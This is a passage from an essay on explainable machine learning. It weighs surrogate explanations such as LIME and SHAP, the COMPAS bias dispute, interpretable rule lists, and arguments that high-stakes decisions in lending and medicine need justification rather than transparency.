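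An account can also be accurate but leave out almost everything of interest. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected a model's output, but not how the model used them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one gives the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen made a similar charge in 2021, writing that the reasons a surrogate offers are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction, or causally related to them. People who rely on these reasons get what the four call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better than before. This may be worse than ignorance, because a patient who wrongly thinks she understands a diagnosis has no reason to ask for more explanation, as she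 could if she knew she didn't understand it.

### The objection as an argument

Philosophers know this charge as the rationalization objection. One reconstruction of it has three premises:

1. A surrogate calculates its outputs differently from the black box.
2. A surrogate does not match the black box's output in every case.
3. If a surrogate differs from the black box in both of these ways, it probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding of the black box.

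Surrogates therefore probably do not give people much understanding. This conclusion is more cautious than "ersatz understanding", since it means only that people learn too little, not that what they learn is fake.

Defenders of surrogates can accept the first two premises. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to highly nonlinear networks, and its fidelity is rarely perfect. Defenders reject the third premise, arguing that scientists learn a great deal from models containing deliberate falsehoods.

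The third premise is also narrower than Rudin's worry. The argument doesn't apply to the perfect-fidelity surrogate in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, because the second premise is false of it, yet that surrogate misrepresents the black box's only ground. The critics would have a stronger case if they objected to misrepresented grounds rather than to imperfect fidelity.

### The dispute over COMPAS

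Misreporting a black box's grounds can make it look worse as well as better. Rudin thinks this happened to COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates the risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. ProPublica fitted it to the scores of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person medium or high risk rather than low. The features were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when the other features were held equal.

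The 45% figure applies to only one kind of defendant. Under the published weights, the odds of a higher score are 61% greater for a Black defendant than for a white one. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences and no later arrest, this difference raises the chance of a higher score from about 18% to 26%, an increase of 45%. For the same man with ten prior offences, the chance rises from 76% to 84%, an increase of 10%.

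ProPublica's regression is in effect a surrogate for COMPAS. ProPublica reported that race is not one of the 137 questions behind its scores, but many readers probably concluded that COMPAS uses race, because the news story said the regression had "isolated the effect of race". Race can affect a COMPAS score only through proxies, and the questionnaire has plausible ones, such as whether a parent ever went to prison.

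Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, now trades as equivant. Its *Response to ProPublica* alleged several statistical errors, including regression models of the wrong form. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the regression was never meant to predict who would reoffend. It was meant to test whether race was associated with higher scores among otherwise similar people, and it found an association.

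In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out what COMPAS depends on, starting with age. According to the company's guide for practitioners, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. Among people of the same age, those with no criminal history should therefore have the lowest scores, and those scores should show what age contributes by itself. The guide's formula multiplied age by a weight, so the lowest scores should have fallen in a straight line as age rose. Instead they fell steeply among young people and more slowly among older ones. According to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), the company later called the formula an informal description.

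The researchers then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general risk score, adding race reduced the typical error by less than 3% in each case. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

A small gain in accuracy is not good evidence of a small effect. In their linear model, adding race reduced the error from 0.572 to 0.562 points on the score's raw scale. Since about half the people in ProPublica's sample were Black, that reduction corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 points between Black defendants and similar defendants who are not Black. For someone under 33, being nearly four years younger makes about the same difference on the researchers' age curve. Other features can also stand in for race,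 in which case leaving race out would reduce accuracy only slightly even if it mattered. The researchers had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can check their hypotheses.

They make a much stronger case for their narrower point, that the success of a model with race in it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. For each such model they built, they found one without race that was almost as accurate.

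ProPublica's published regression sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although Rudin and colleagues say it treated age as having a straight-line effect. The bands have a similar flaw to a straight line because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, even though the younger person scores about 0.7 points higher on the researchers' curve. The median age in the county's data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the regression's estimate for race may include some of the effect of age.

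The regression was only part of ProPublica's case. ProPublica also found that, among people with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. That disparity exists whatever the score is based on. Rudin and colleagues reply that age alone can produce a disparity. The rule "predict arrest for anyone aged 24 or under" wrongly flags Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for COMPAS is about twice that, but they say a simple model using age and prior offences has a gap just as large. Their reply shows that the disparity doesn't reveal what the score is based on, but not that the disparity is acceptable. People can reasonably object to a score that wrongly flags one race twice as often as another.

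Nobody outside the company can say whether COMPAS uses race, directly or by proxy, but a surrogate can lead to a false accusation of this kind. Suppose the lender in the segregated city refuses everyone in the south and pays no attention to group. A developer who knew the applicants' groups but not their addresses would get the surrogate rule "refuse if in B", with a fidelity of 0.95. A journalist who published that rule as the lender's reason for refusing people would be wrong. But the lender would still be refusing 95% of group B and 5% of group A, so the people in B would still have something to complain about.

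### Deciding with a readable model

Rudin's remedy is to make the decision itself with a model that people can read. Such a model has a restricted form, such as a few rules or a short list of points, and its explanations give the real grounds for its decisions because they consist of the rules it applies. MYCIN's explanations had the same advantage, but in Rudin's approach a computer learns the rules from data.

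One program that does this, CORELS, searches for the list of rules with the lowest total of training errors plus a penalty for each rule. Unlike a surrogate, it learns from what people actually did. On the Broward County data it took less than a minute to find the best possible list. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
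- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. Outside her group, Dressel and Farid (2018) similarly report in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that a linear model with only two features is nearly equivalent to COMPAS.

COMPAS is not very hard to match, however. Experts designed it without machine learning, and only 61% of the people it rated as medium or high risk in ProPublica's data were arrested again within two years. Matching it shows that its secrecy adds no accuracy, but not that complexity never does. Rudin and colleagues provide better evidence by reporting that even the most powerful machine-learning methods predict reoffending no better than very simple rules.

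Rudin thinks this is common when the data come as a table of meaningful features. When her team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the methods they compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. There is also a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. If many models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), at least one may be simple.

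The loss of accuracy is not always so small. In Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance costs, a linear model trained on the real data explained 9 percentage points less of the variation than a neural network. A linear model is only one kind of readable model, and a short decision tree might have done better. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) write that current methods can find short trees and rule sets about as accurate as black boxes. They cite earlier work for this, however, and their own experiments concern how to stop people copying a model. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in performance, though she thinks developers can build some readability into them. On present evidence, an organisation with tabular data has no good reason to assume that it needs a black box, and it won't know how much accuracy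 a readable model would lose until it has tried to build a good one.

Rudin suggests making organisations try readable models first. One proposal would legally forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the organisation must prove that no readable model comes close in accuracy, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever be used for such decisions. Proving this would be hard, since CORELS can certify the best list of rules but not the best readable model of every kind. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate the readable alternatives are, seems much more workable.

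A readable model also lets people check a decision for mistakes. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score. He later found the wrong entry on his form, but he could not show that it had affected the score because the formula was secret. Rudin estimates that if 1% of entries are wrong on a form of more than 130 items, over half the forms will contain a mistake (73% for exactly 130 items). In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the questionnaire does not feed into the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 items. At the same error rate, up to 23% of those scores would contain a mistake, which is still a lot when someone's release depends on the score.

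### What a readable model can still hide

Rules may be readable and still be unacceptable. The first rule in the CORELS list applies only to men, so the list openly uses a sensitive feature. The list also counts prior offences, and a person's record depends partly on where the police look for crime. Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using the list, but that its advantage is that people can see what it does and criticise it. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova replied that when bias comes from unrepresentative data, a simple model may not make it easier to detect. She is right that people can't tell from the list alone whether the arrest records behind it are fair.

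An organisation can also keep a readable model secret. COMPAS may be an example, since Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the model if the company published it. The company told Rudin and colleagues that every agency using its scores has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but the people they score do not have that access.

Zhong and colleagues show how a lender could keep most of a readable model secret while giving a true explanation of every refusal. They want to protect lenders from competitors who submit many applications and use the answers to copy the model. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an income under $5,000, and a 19-year-old with a lower income applies. The lender tells her that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but it hides that the lender also refuses older people with such incomes.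 The method chooses added conditions, such as the one on age, so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's data as possible, within a limit on length. Zhong and colleagues write that the explanations would ideally reveal little more than no explanation would.

They call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that applied to the applicant, even if it adds others. They defend this by pointing out that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decisions. But the applicant's age is not a ground for the refusal, because the lender would have refused her at 30 as well. If the explanation mentions her age, she could easily conclude that she should wait until she is 21 to reapply.

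The method's explanations are still more honest than a surrogate's in one respect, because they have to include a condition that led to the refusal. If the lender's only rule were "refuse if in group B", every permitted explanation would have to mention group B. But when two rules apply to the same person, the lender needs to report only one. A lender that refuses everyone in group B and everyone with a low income could tell a low-income applicant from group B only about her income. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons, but she wouldn't learn from it that the lender would still refuse her if her income rose.

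## The view that imperfect surrogates still explain

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but someone who learns the law comes to understand why a balloon swells as it rises.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher used examples like this to answer the rationalization objection. The objection assumes that a surrogate probably gives little understanding if it calculates its outputs differently from the black box and sometimes gets them wrong. The gas law has both faults. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal atmospheric pressure, it differs by less than 1% from the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules. If the gas is compressed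 to a fiftieth of its volume, the law gives a pressure about a quarter too high. Physicists know roughly where the law stops working and use another one there.

Fleisher thinks understanding comes in degrees. On the account he adopts, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the information it gives about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in what happens when one factor changes and the rest stay the same. An applicant therefore understands to some degree why she was refused if she can work out what would have happened had she missed fewer payments.

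Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* also makes understanding the goal. According to Knoks and Raleigh's *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, he agrees with the critics that a surrogate cannot explain a black box in the traditional sense, because an explanation has to be true. He thinks it can still give the kind of understanding an engineer gets from analysing a collapsed bridge with Newton's physics, which is also strictly false. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* extends the comparison to short rule lists and small decision trees that describe a black box as a whole.

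### Three marks of a useful idealization

Bad models also contain falsehoods, so Fleisher needs a way to recognise which ones are useful. He describes three benefits of idealizations and argues that LIME provides all three.

Idealizations simplify a model so that people can understand it. Nobody could follow a model of an economy that included everything that affects the economy. Similarly, LIME replaces a network that may have billions of connections with a linear equation that a person could work out on paper. Fleisher admits that this simplicity proves little by itself, because it is easy to make a simple model that is plainly wrong.

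Idealizations can also show what makes no difference. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so when a law sets the attraction to zero, they understand that it is too weak to matter in the conditions the law covers. Similarly, LIME gives unimportant features a weight of zero, or greys out the unimportant parts of a picture. In one of Fleisher's examples, the wolves in a program's training pictures happened to be standing in snow. The program seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME highlighted the snow in the background and not the animals.

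Finally, an idealization can isolate one causal pattern by leaving out other real ones. Vampire bats feed blood to bats that have failed to find a meal. Biologists model this as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes chance from inheritance. Chance does affect which traits spread, but including it would make the effect of returning favours harder to see. Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar by considering only cases close to the applicant's own. It may give no weight to a feature that would have to change enormously to alter the decision, which suits an applicant who is more likely to want to know what a small rise in income would do.

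Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence, but not proof, that a falsehood is a useful idealization. The model also has to predict well and meet the other standards scientists apply.

### A surrogate with no entry for race

The surrogate for the segregated city, "refuse if south", is simple, but it omits group, which is the lender's only ground for refusal. If we read that omission as a flag, we will wrongly conclude that group makes no difference.

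The gas law doesn't mislead physicists in this way because they already know that molecules attract one another. They can't take the zero literally, so they look for another meaning. But few people would find it absurd that a lender ignores race, and the lender may want them to believe it. Whether readers take a zero for race literally or as a flag, they will conclude that race didn't matter.

A zero can also come from missing data or a preference for short rules, as described earlier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most methods for scoring features measure associations, and that the scores show causal effects only under assumptions that seldom hold. LIME does at least test the black box on altered inputs, but it averages over them, so a feature that makes refusal more likely in some and less likely in others can get a weight near zero.

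A defender of surrogates could appeal to the bat example. If biologists may leave out a real cause to isolate another, a lender should be allowed to leave out race to show how missed payments affect its decisions. This is sometimes reasonable. In the earlier example, the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment and everyone in group C, but the surrogate uses only missed payments. A majority applicant who has missed a payment learns from it exactly what she needs to know, which is that a clean record would have got her the loan. But a group C applicant who has missed a payment would be misled into the same conclusion, since the lender would have refused her even with a clean record.

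The same surrogate can therefore be a useful idealization for one person and a deception for another. Fleisher's account supports this, because he says that which causal patterns are relevant depends on the interests of the people receiving the explanation. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, an abstract for a 2022 philosophy of science conference, likewise makes the choice of idealization depend on the audience. Someone who wants to know about discrimination could accept a surrogate that leaves out the finer details of credit history, but not one that leaves out race, because that is the pattern she is asking about. Fleisher lists discovering that a lender relies on race or gender among the benefits of methods like LIME.

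Another difficulty with his account is that flagging and isolating give a zero opposite meanings. A zero used as a flag means that the feature makes no difference, but a feature set to zero to isolate something else may make a large difference. Fleisher says that LIME does both, but its output doesn't show which meaning applies. Biologists don't have this problem with the bat model because they know how bats reproduce. A lender could largely solve it by adding a sentence: "We made this account without data on race, so it cannot show whether race affected the decision." That would be honest, but it would leave the question about discrimination unanswered.

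*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this more exact by defining an explanation as a surrogate that answers a chosen set of causal questions about a system. It measures the surrogate's fidelity by how far those answers are from the true ones. Suppose the set includes "Would this decision change if only the applicant's group changed?" Anyone relying on the surrogate for the segregated city would always answer no and always be wrong. Without that question, the same surrogate may score very well. So whoever picks the questions largely decides whether a surrogate counts as faithful.

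### Knowing what a model leaves out

Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that a simplified surrogate can in principle give some real understanding. But they object that a scientist who simplifies a physical process chooses what to leave out and has a reasonable idea of how much it matters. With a neural network, people don't know how the inputs lead to the output, so they can't tell what the surrogate has left out or when it might become important. Knoks and Raleigh also cite the philosopher Juan Durán, who compares surrogates to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accounts for the way planets sometimes seem to move backwards but gives no true understanding of why.

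Fleisher replies that science in general is in this position. We know about the evolution of bats or the behaviour of subatomic particles only through models, and we trust the models that predict and explain well. Ptolemy's model is a problem for this reply, since astronomers made useful predictions with it for centuries.

A better reply is that black boxes are much easier to experiment on than bats. Anyone who can submit applications to a lender's program can change only the applicant's race and see whether the output changes. For that one feature, the experiment provides the independent check that Knoks and Raleigh find missing. An applicant who receives only the surrogate can't run the experiment, so she depends on someone else having run it. Fleisher claims only that nothing rules surrogates out in principle, and he accepts that current methods may often fall short. For the same decision,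 LIME can rank different features as most important than SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features.

### Sullivan's tests

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks what would make a particular surrogate a successful idealization. She begins with an idealization that failed. In 2021 a Dutch health institute modelled how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed the assumption because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. The ideal gas law is also false, so falsehood alone can't explain why the Dutch idealization failed.

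The gas law has the advantage that physicists can check what it leaves out. They can add terms one at a time for the interactions between molecules, and at low pressure and high temperature each new term contributes less than the last. They therefore know that in those conditions the law distorts only things that make no real difference. Sullivan takes this standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who calls a model that meets it a minimalist idealization.

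Her framework has five parts:

- the purpose, such as helping an applicant understand a refusal or get it reversed;
- the idealization practice, meaning the methods of simplifying and the case for using them;
- the ideals behind the practice, such as simplicity;
- the rules, which turn the ideals into tests that researchers can run;
- the user-facing explanation, which is what the applicant actually sees.

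An idealization succeeds if each part is sound and they all fit together. Sullivan suggests two main rules for surrogates. The map rule requires the surrogate s to give the same output as the black box b for every input:

s(x) = b(x) for every x.

The elimination rule concerns a single decision. Write X for the applicant's features and I for the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any of them must leave the black box's decision unchanged:

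b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features taken from I.

Either rule can also be made probabilistic, so that it only has to hold often enough. Sullivan thinks this may be sufficient for finding faults in a model, but that a person who receives a decision will usually want the actual reason for it rather than the most probable one.

The earlier lender examples show why one rule is not enough. If everyone in A lives in the north and everyone in B in the south, "refuse if south" matches the lender's decision for every real applicant, so it passes the map rule on the lender's own records. It fails the elimination rule, because a refused applicant from B would get the loan if her group changed and nothing else did. Now take a lender that refuses everyone in B and everyone with a low income. If it tells a low-income applicant from B that her income was the reason, the explanation passes the elimination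 rule, since the lender would refuse her whatever her group. But "refuse if low income" fails the map rule once someone in B with a high income applies. Sullivan suggests that a minimalist idealization may have to pass both rules.

She finds that LIME and SHAP fail. They don't satisfy the map rule, and in a comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box. She knows of no experiment that tests the elimination rule directly, so she relies on the fact that researchers have deliberately built models whose most important feature both methods miss.

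These verdicts are less certain than the framework. A strict map rule sets a higher standard than the gas law meets, because the law's predictions are slightly off even for a thin gas. The attacks show that someone can build a model that LIME misrepresents, but they don't measure how often LIME misses a ground in a model built without that aim.

Sullivan also examines counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change that would have reversed a decision. Their supporters say they can't be false, because they come from the black box itself. Suppose a lender requires an income of $30,000 from people in A and $50,000 from people in B. It could truthfully tell an applicant from B who earns $40,000 that another $10,000 in income would have got her the loan. This advice is useful, but it hides that the lender would have approved her with the same income if she had been in A.

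Under the framework, the fault is a mismatch between the explanation's purpose and its presentation. Advice on how to reverse a decision must be limited to things the applicant can change, so it cannot mention race even if race mattered most. Sullivan considers this omission legitimate as long as the lender makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining why it refused her. The advice must also account for the fact that, outside the model, changing one thing often changes others. For example, a new job may raise the applicant's income but shorten her time with her current employer. Most methods for generating such advice don't try to model these links.

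One of her remedies is to use several imperfect methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. For example, an attack designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

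### Explanations that help doctors

A different defence is that these explanations are useful whether or not they report how a system works. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations produced after the fact can help doctors predict what a system will do, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. In one study it cites, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system showed them which parts of an X-ray had influenced it. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another study it cites found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs.

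Hatherley and colleagues also accuse the critics of a double standard. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, as Clancey found with physicians, and we rely on them anyway. This is true, but it may be a reason to check experts more carefully. Software is also far easier to check, because a hospital can run the same scan through it again with one detail altered, while a doctor asked to repeat last week's diagnosis would remember the first one.

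The evidence on accuracy is good but limited, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations made decisions worse. The argument is weakest on justification. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own role. They accept that lack of money is a good justification, but note that it can't reliably guide anyone's actions, because finding the money wouldn't change his mind. If a doctor repeats a system's inaccurate explanation to a patient, it can't reliably guide her actions either. Hatherley and colleagues suggest supporting such explanations with information about who designed the system, how they tested it and how reliable it is. That information could well justify relying on the system, but it would do so equally well without the explanation.

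### From the model to the world

Scientists increasingly use explanations of a model to learn about what the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that such explanations can't establish how the world works, even if they are perfectly faithful and the model is perfectly reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens. Neither standard requires the model to reach its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

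They develop the argument through three cases. In the first, networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations correctly showed this reliance, and researchers confirmed it by swapping the markers between images. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so ordinary testing exposed the problem.

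In the second case, ordinary testing can't help. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and one that detects disease will make the same predictions in all of them. Only an image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one could distinguish the two models, and researchers would have to know enough about the disease to produce that image or find such a patient.

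The third case has no misleading feature. Two models predict perfectly for every possible input, but only one works the way nature does. Both can have fully faithful explanations, so a scientist who knows only that her model is fully reliable and its explanation fully faithful can't tell which of the two she has. If she believes that her model reveals nature's mechanism, she can be right only by luck.

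The argument is valid, but few scientists may make the mistake it describes. Oh and Jin themselves say that a scientist wouldn't publish a claim about a mechanism based only on a reliable model and a faithful explanation, but would also consult what is already known about the mechanism and run further experiments. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing. They leave open the harder question of what evidence would be enough to confirm one, which working scientists need to answer.

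Their argument doesn't count against using a surrogate to explain a lender's decision, because the black box is what needs explaining. It does apply if the lender then defends its rule. Suppose a surrogate correctly shows that the black box rejects applicants who live in the south, and that the black box predicts defaults well. The lender still couldn't conclude that living in the south makes people default. Perhaps people there default because employers pay less, and an applicant with a secure, well-paid job would repay as reliably as anyone in the north.

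## The view that people are owed justification first

An applicant who learns a lender's true reason for refusing her a loan may still not know whether it is a good one. In 2026 the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued that she should hear why the decision was correct, if it was. They think a program that can provide this justification doesn't also need to show how it works.

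They call a program transparent if people can examine how it reaches its outputs, either directly or through a surrogate that accurately represents the grounds for those outputs. They call it justifiable if it helps people understand why its decisions are correct. A decision is correct if it meets the standards for decisions of its kind. For example, a medical treatment should suit the patient's interests and priorities.

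Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a black box that makes recommendations and a companion program, trained on the relevant subjects, including moral philosophy, that writes an argument for each one. A person reads the argument and decides whether to follow the recommendation. The argument may not match how the black box reached its recommendation, and they call it a post-hoc rationalization. As long as nobody presents it as the black box's actual basis for the recommendation, it is simply a justification.

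Their main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably leave him with mouth ulcers and little appetite. Dave comes from a culture in which food matters a great deal, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. The program recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which is correlated with his preferences. If Dave learned only that the program had used his ethnicity, he might reject good advice. Susan would see what she had missed if she were given an argument based on how much food matters to Dave.

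The example is persuasive partly because we know from the start that palliative care is right for Dave. A real patient wouldn't know which treatment was right for him, but if he learned that the program had used his ethnicity to guess what he cares about, he would know to check that guess.

### Fairness, planning, disputes and trust

Muralidharan and Savulescu consider four goals that people usually give as reasons for transparency, and argue that justification serves each at least as well.

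Fairness is the hardest of these for Muralidharan and Savulescu. They describe a Black loan applicant, Sam, whose credit score is 680. The program rejects him, and the companion program's stated reason is that his score is below 720. But the program rejects similar white applicants only if they score below about 660. A sensible bank could use either threshold, so a banker who looks at one case at a time will see nothing wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that this is unfair, and they propose auditing the stated reasons for consistency, without looking inside the program.

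They add that looking inside the program would not settle the matter, because a program can use race and still treat people fairly. Past injustice affects people's ability to repay in ways that a bank's other data may not capture, so an accurate program will tend to use race or a proxy for it. Two applicants who differ only in race may then differ in how likely they are to repay, and treating them differently doesn't break the rule that like cases should be treated alike. They accept that lending this way may be unjust in a broader sense. But a lender could offer this defence only if it knew that its program used race and that race improved the predictions. To know that the program used race, the lender would need some of the transparency that they say it can do without.

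An audit for consistency amounts to measuring the fidelity of the stated rule. Such an audit would expose Sam's bank, which approves white applicants with his score. But if everyone in the segregated city lived in their own group's district and the lender gave its rule as "refuse if south", the lender would pass.

Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a similar case in which a bank's program requires a score of 710 from Indian applicants, while the companion program gives the threshold as 700 for everyone. By chance, no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. They think the bank's decisions are fair, because the banker decides by the stated threshold and would have made the same decisions without the program. If an Indian applicant scored 705, she should notice that the stated reason for rejecting him was false and approve the loan. Their defence therefore depends on the banker applying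 the standard herself, and it doesn't cover a bank that lets the program decide.

People also want to know how a program works so that they can plan. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that Sam can't stop being Black, but he can try to keep a good credit score and a steady job. If he meets reasonable standards, a banker who looks for a justification for refusing him won't find one.

This may be too hopeful. The applicant at the start of this report was refused a loan because of her postcode and two missed payments, but the bank could have justified the refusal by citing her debts. Suppose it does, and she pays them off. Her score is still 50, so the program recommends refusal again, and the companion program can now cite her missed payments instead. The banker may find both arguments reasonable, but the applicant has spent a year paying off debts that didn't affect the program's recommendation.

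Muralidharan and Savulescu hold that a person who disputes a decision should be able to overturn it only if it fails to meet the right standards, regardless of how the program reached it. On this view, Dave has no complaint about the use of his ethnicity. Sam does have a complaint, but only because the bank gave conflicting reasons for similar cases.

Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument about trust is better. Reading a program's arguments might make the final decisions more reliable, whereas seeing how the program works doesn't make it more reliable. There is no sound argument for a wrong decision, so to defend one the companion program would have to get a fact wrong or make a bad inference, which an expert may notice. Biran and McKeown's experiment, in which justifications helped people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, gives this some support. A doctor who understands the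 reasons for a treatment can also take responsibility for it, which makes her easier to trust. Muralidharan and Savulescu admit that a bad argument may still fool people. Checking arguments for errors also works only when just one decision is correct. In Sam's case a reasonable person could decide either way, and the argument for refusing him contains no mistake.

### A place in the kidney queue

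Savulescu also wrote on this theme with Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen, who had earlier criticised surrogates for giving people "ersatz understanding". In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) still think that surrogates fail to give the real reasons for a program's decisions. They conclude that organisations should stop promising those reasons for black boxes and offer moral reasons instead. They consider a decision justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms.

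In one example, a program has placed a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. A list of feature weights from LIME would not show him whether he deserves to be there. A justification would compare his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years he might gain with those of other patients. It might also include the principle that his race must never count.

Babic and colleagues then describe who is in the queue of 100 patients. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the next 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, though they allow that a random draw might justify it in some circumstances.

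The random draw is not a believable defence, since it would have only about a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of putting all 50 white patients first. But "sickest first", "oldest first" and "white patients first" would all produce exactly this order. In another example, about a flu outbreak, they accept that treating the sickest first can be justified even if it favours white patients, provided those patients really are sicker. A hospital could therefore offer Tom a respectable reason whichever rule its program followed. The principle that race must never count also concerns the program's grounds, so nobody can show that a hospital kept to it without finding out what those grounds were. A random draw likewise justifies Tom's place only if it actually happened.

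They compare justification to an appeal, in which a judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not the trial judge's actual motives. In a footnote they make an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. But if a bribe matters however good the written opinion is, it is hard to see why ruling against someone because of her race shouldn't matter too.

The essay and Savulescu's other paper also differ on who should write the justifications. Babic and colleagues think that people should generally write them, because a program can learn what most people believe is right, but not whether those beliefs are correct. They also worry that justifications could be used to placate people. This danger is greater if a machine can produce a respectable argument for any decision without effort.

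### Reasons of the kind people give

A more modest position holds that a stated reason must match what a program does but needn't describe how the program does it. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we can often judge a program's decision from the sort of reasons people give for their own. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so. They don't ask what happened in the councillors' brains. People can then argue about whether the council's reason was a good one.

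Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, whether or not it literally wants anything. Similarly, we can treat the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow as if it believed that snow indicates a wolf. We can see that this is a bad reason without understanding the network.

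He says the account must be short enough to understand and must predict the program's outputs, including those for new inputs, at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what they do. He thinks it is unfair to demand more of machines than of people who do the same job, since human brains are at least as hard to understand. The standard for prediction may be low, since he concedes that people's reasons may rarely predict their choices.

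Unlike Muralidharan and Savulescu, Zerilli wants the actual reasons for a decision, and he uses prediction to check that he has them. But a rule can predict well without giving those reasons, as "refuse if south" does in the segregated city. Zerilli discusses the reverse case, in which a model uses age and criminal history but an account of it cites race. He calls the account somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicts the scores. If good predictions are enough to make an account valuable, then an account that cites address and hides the model's use of race would be valuable too.

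He also accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One program associated asthma with a higher chance of recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively. Someone who knew only about this association could not tell whether to act on the program's advice.

### The system, the rule and the decision

These writers variously apply justification to the use of a system, a rule the system follows, or a single decision. To justify using a system, an organisation has to show that the system is reliable and suited to the task. To justify a rule, it has to show that the feature the rule relies on is a good and permissible reason for that kind of decision. Neither is enough to justify a decision about a particular person.

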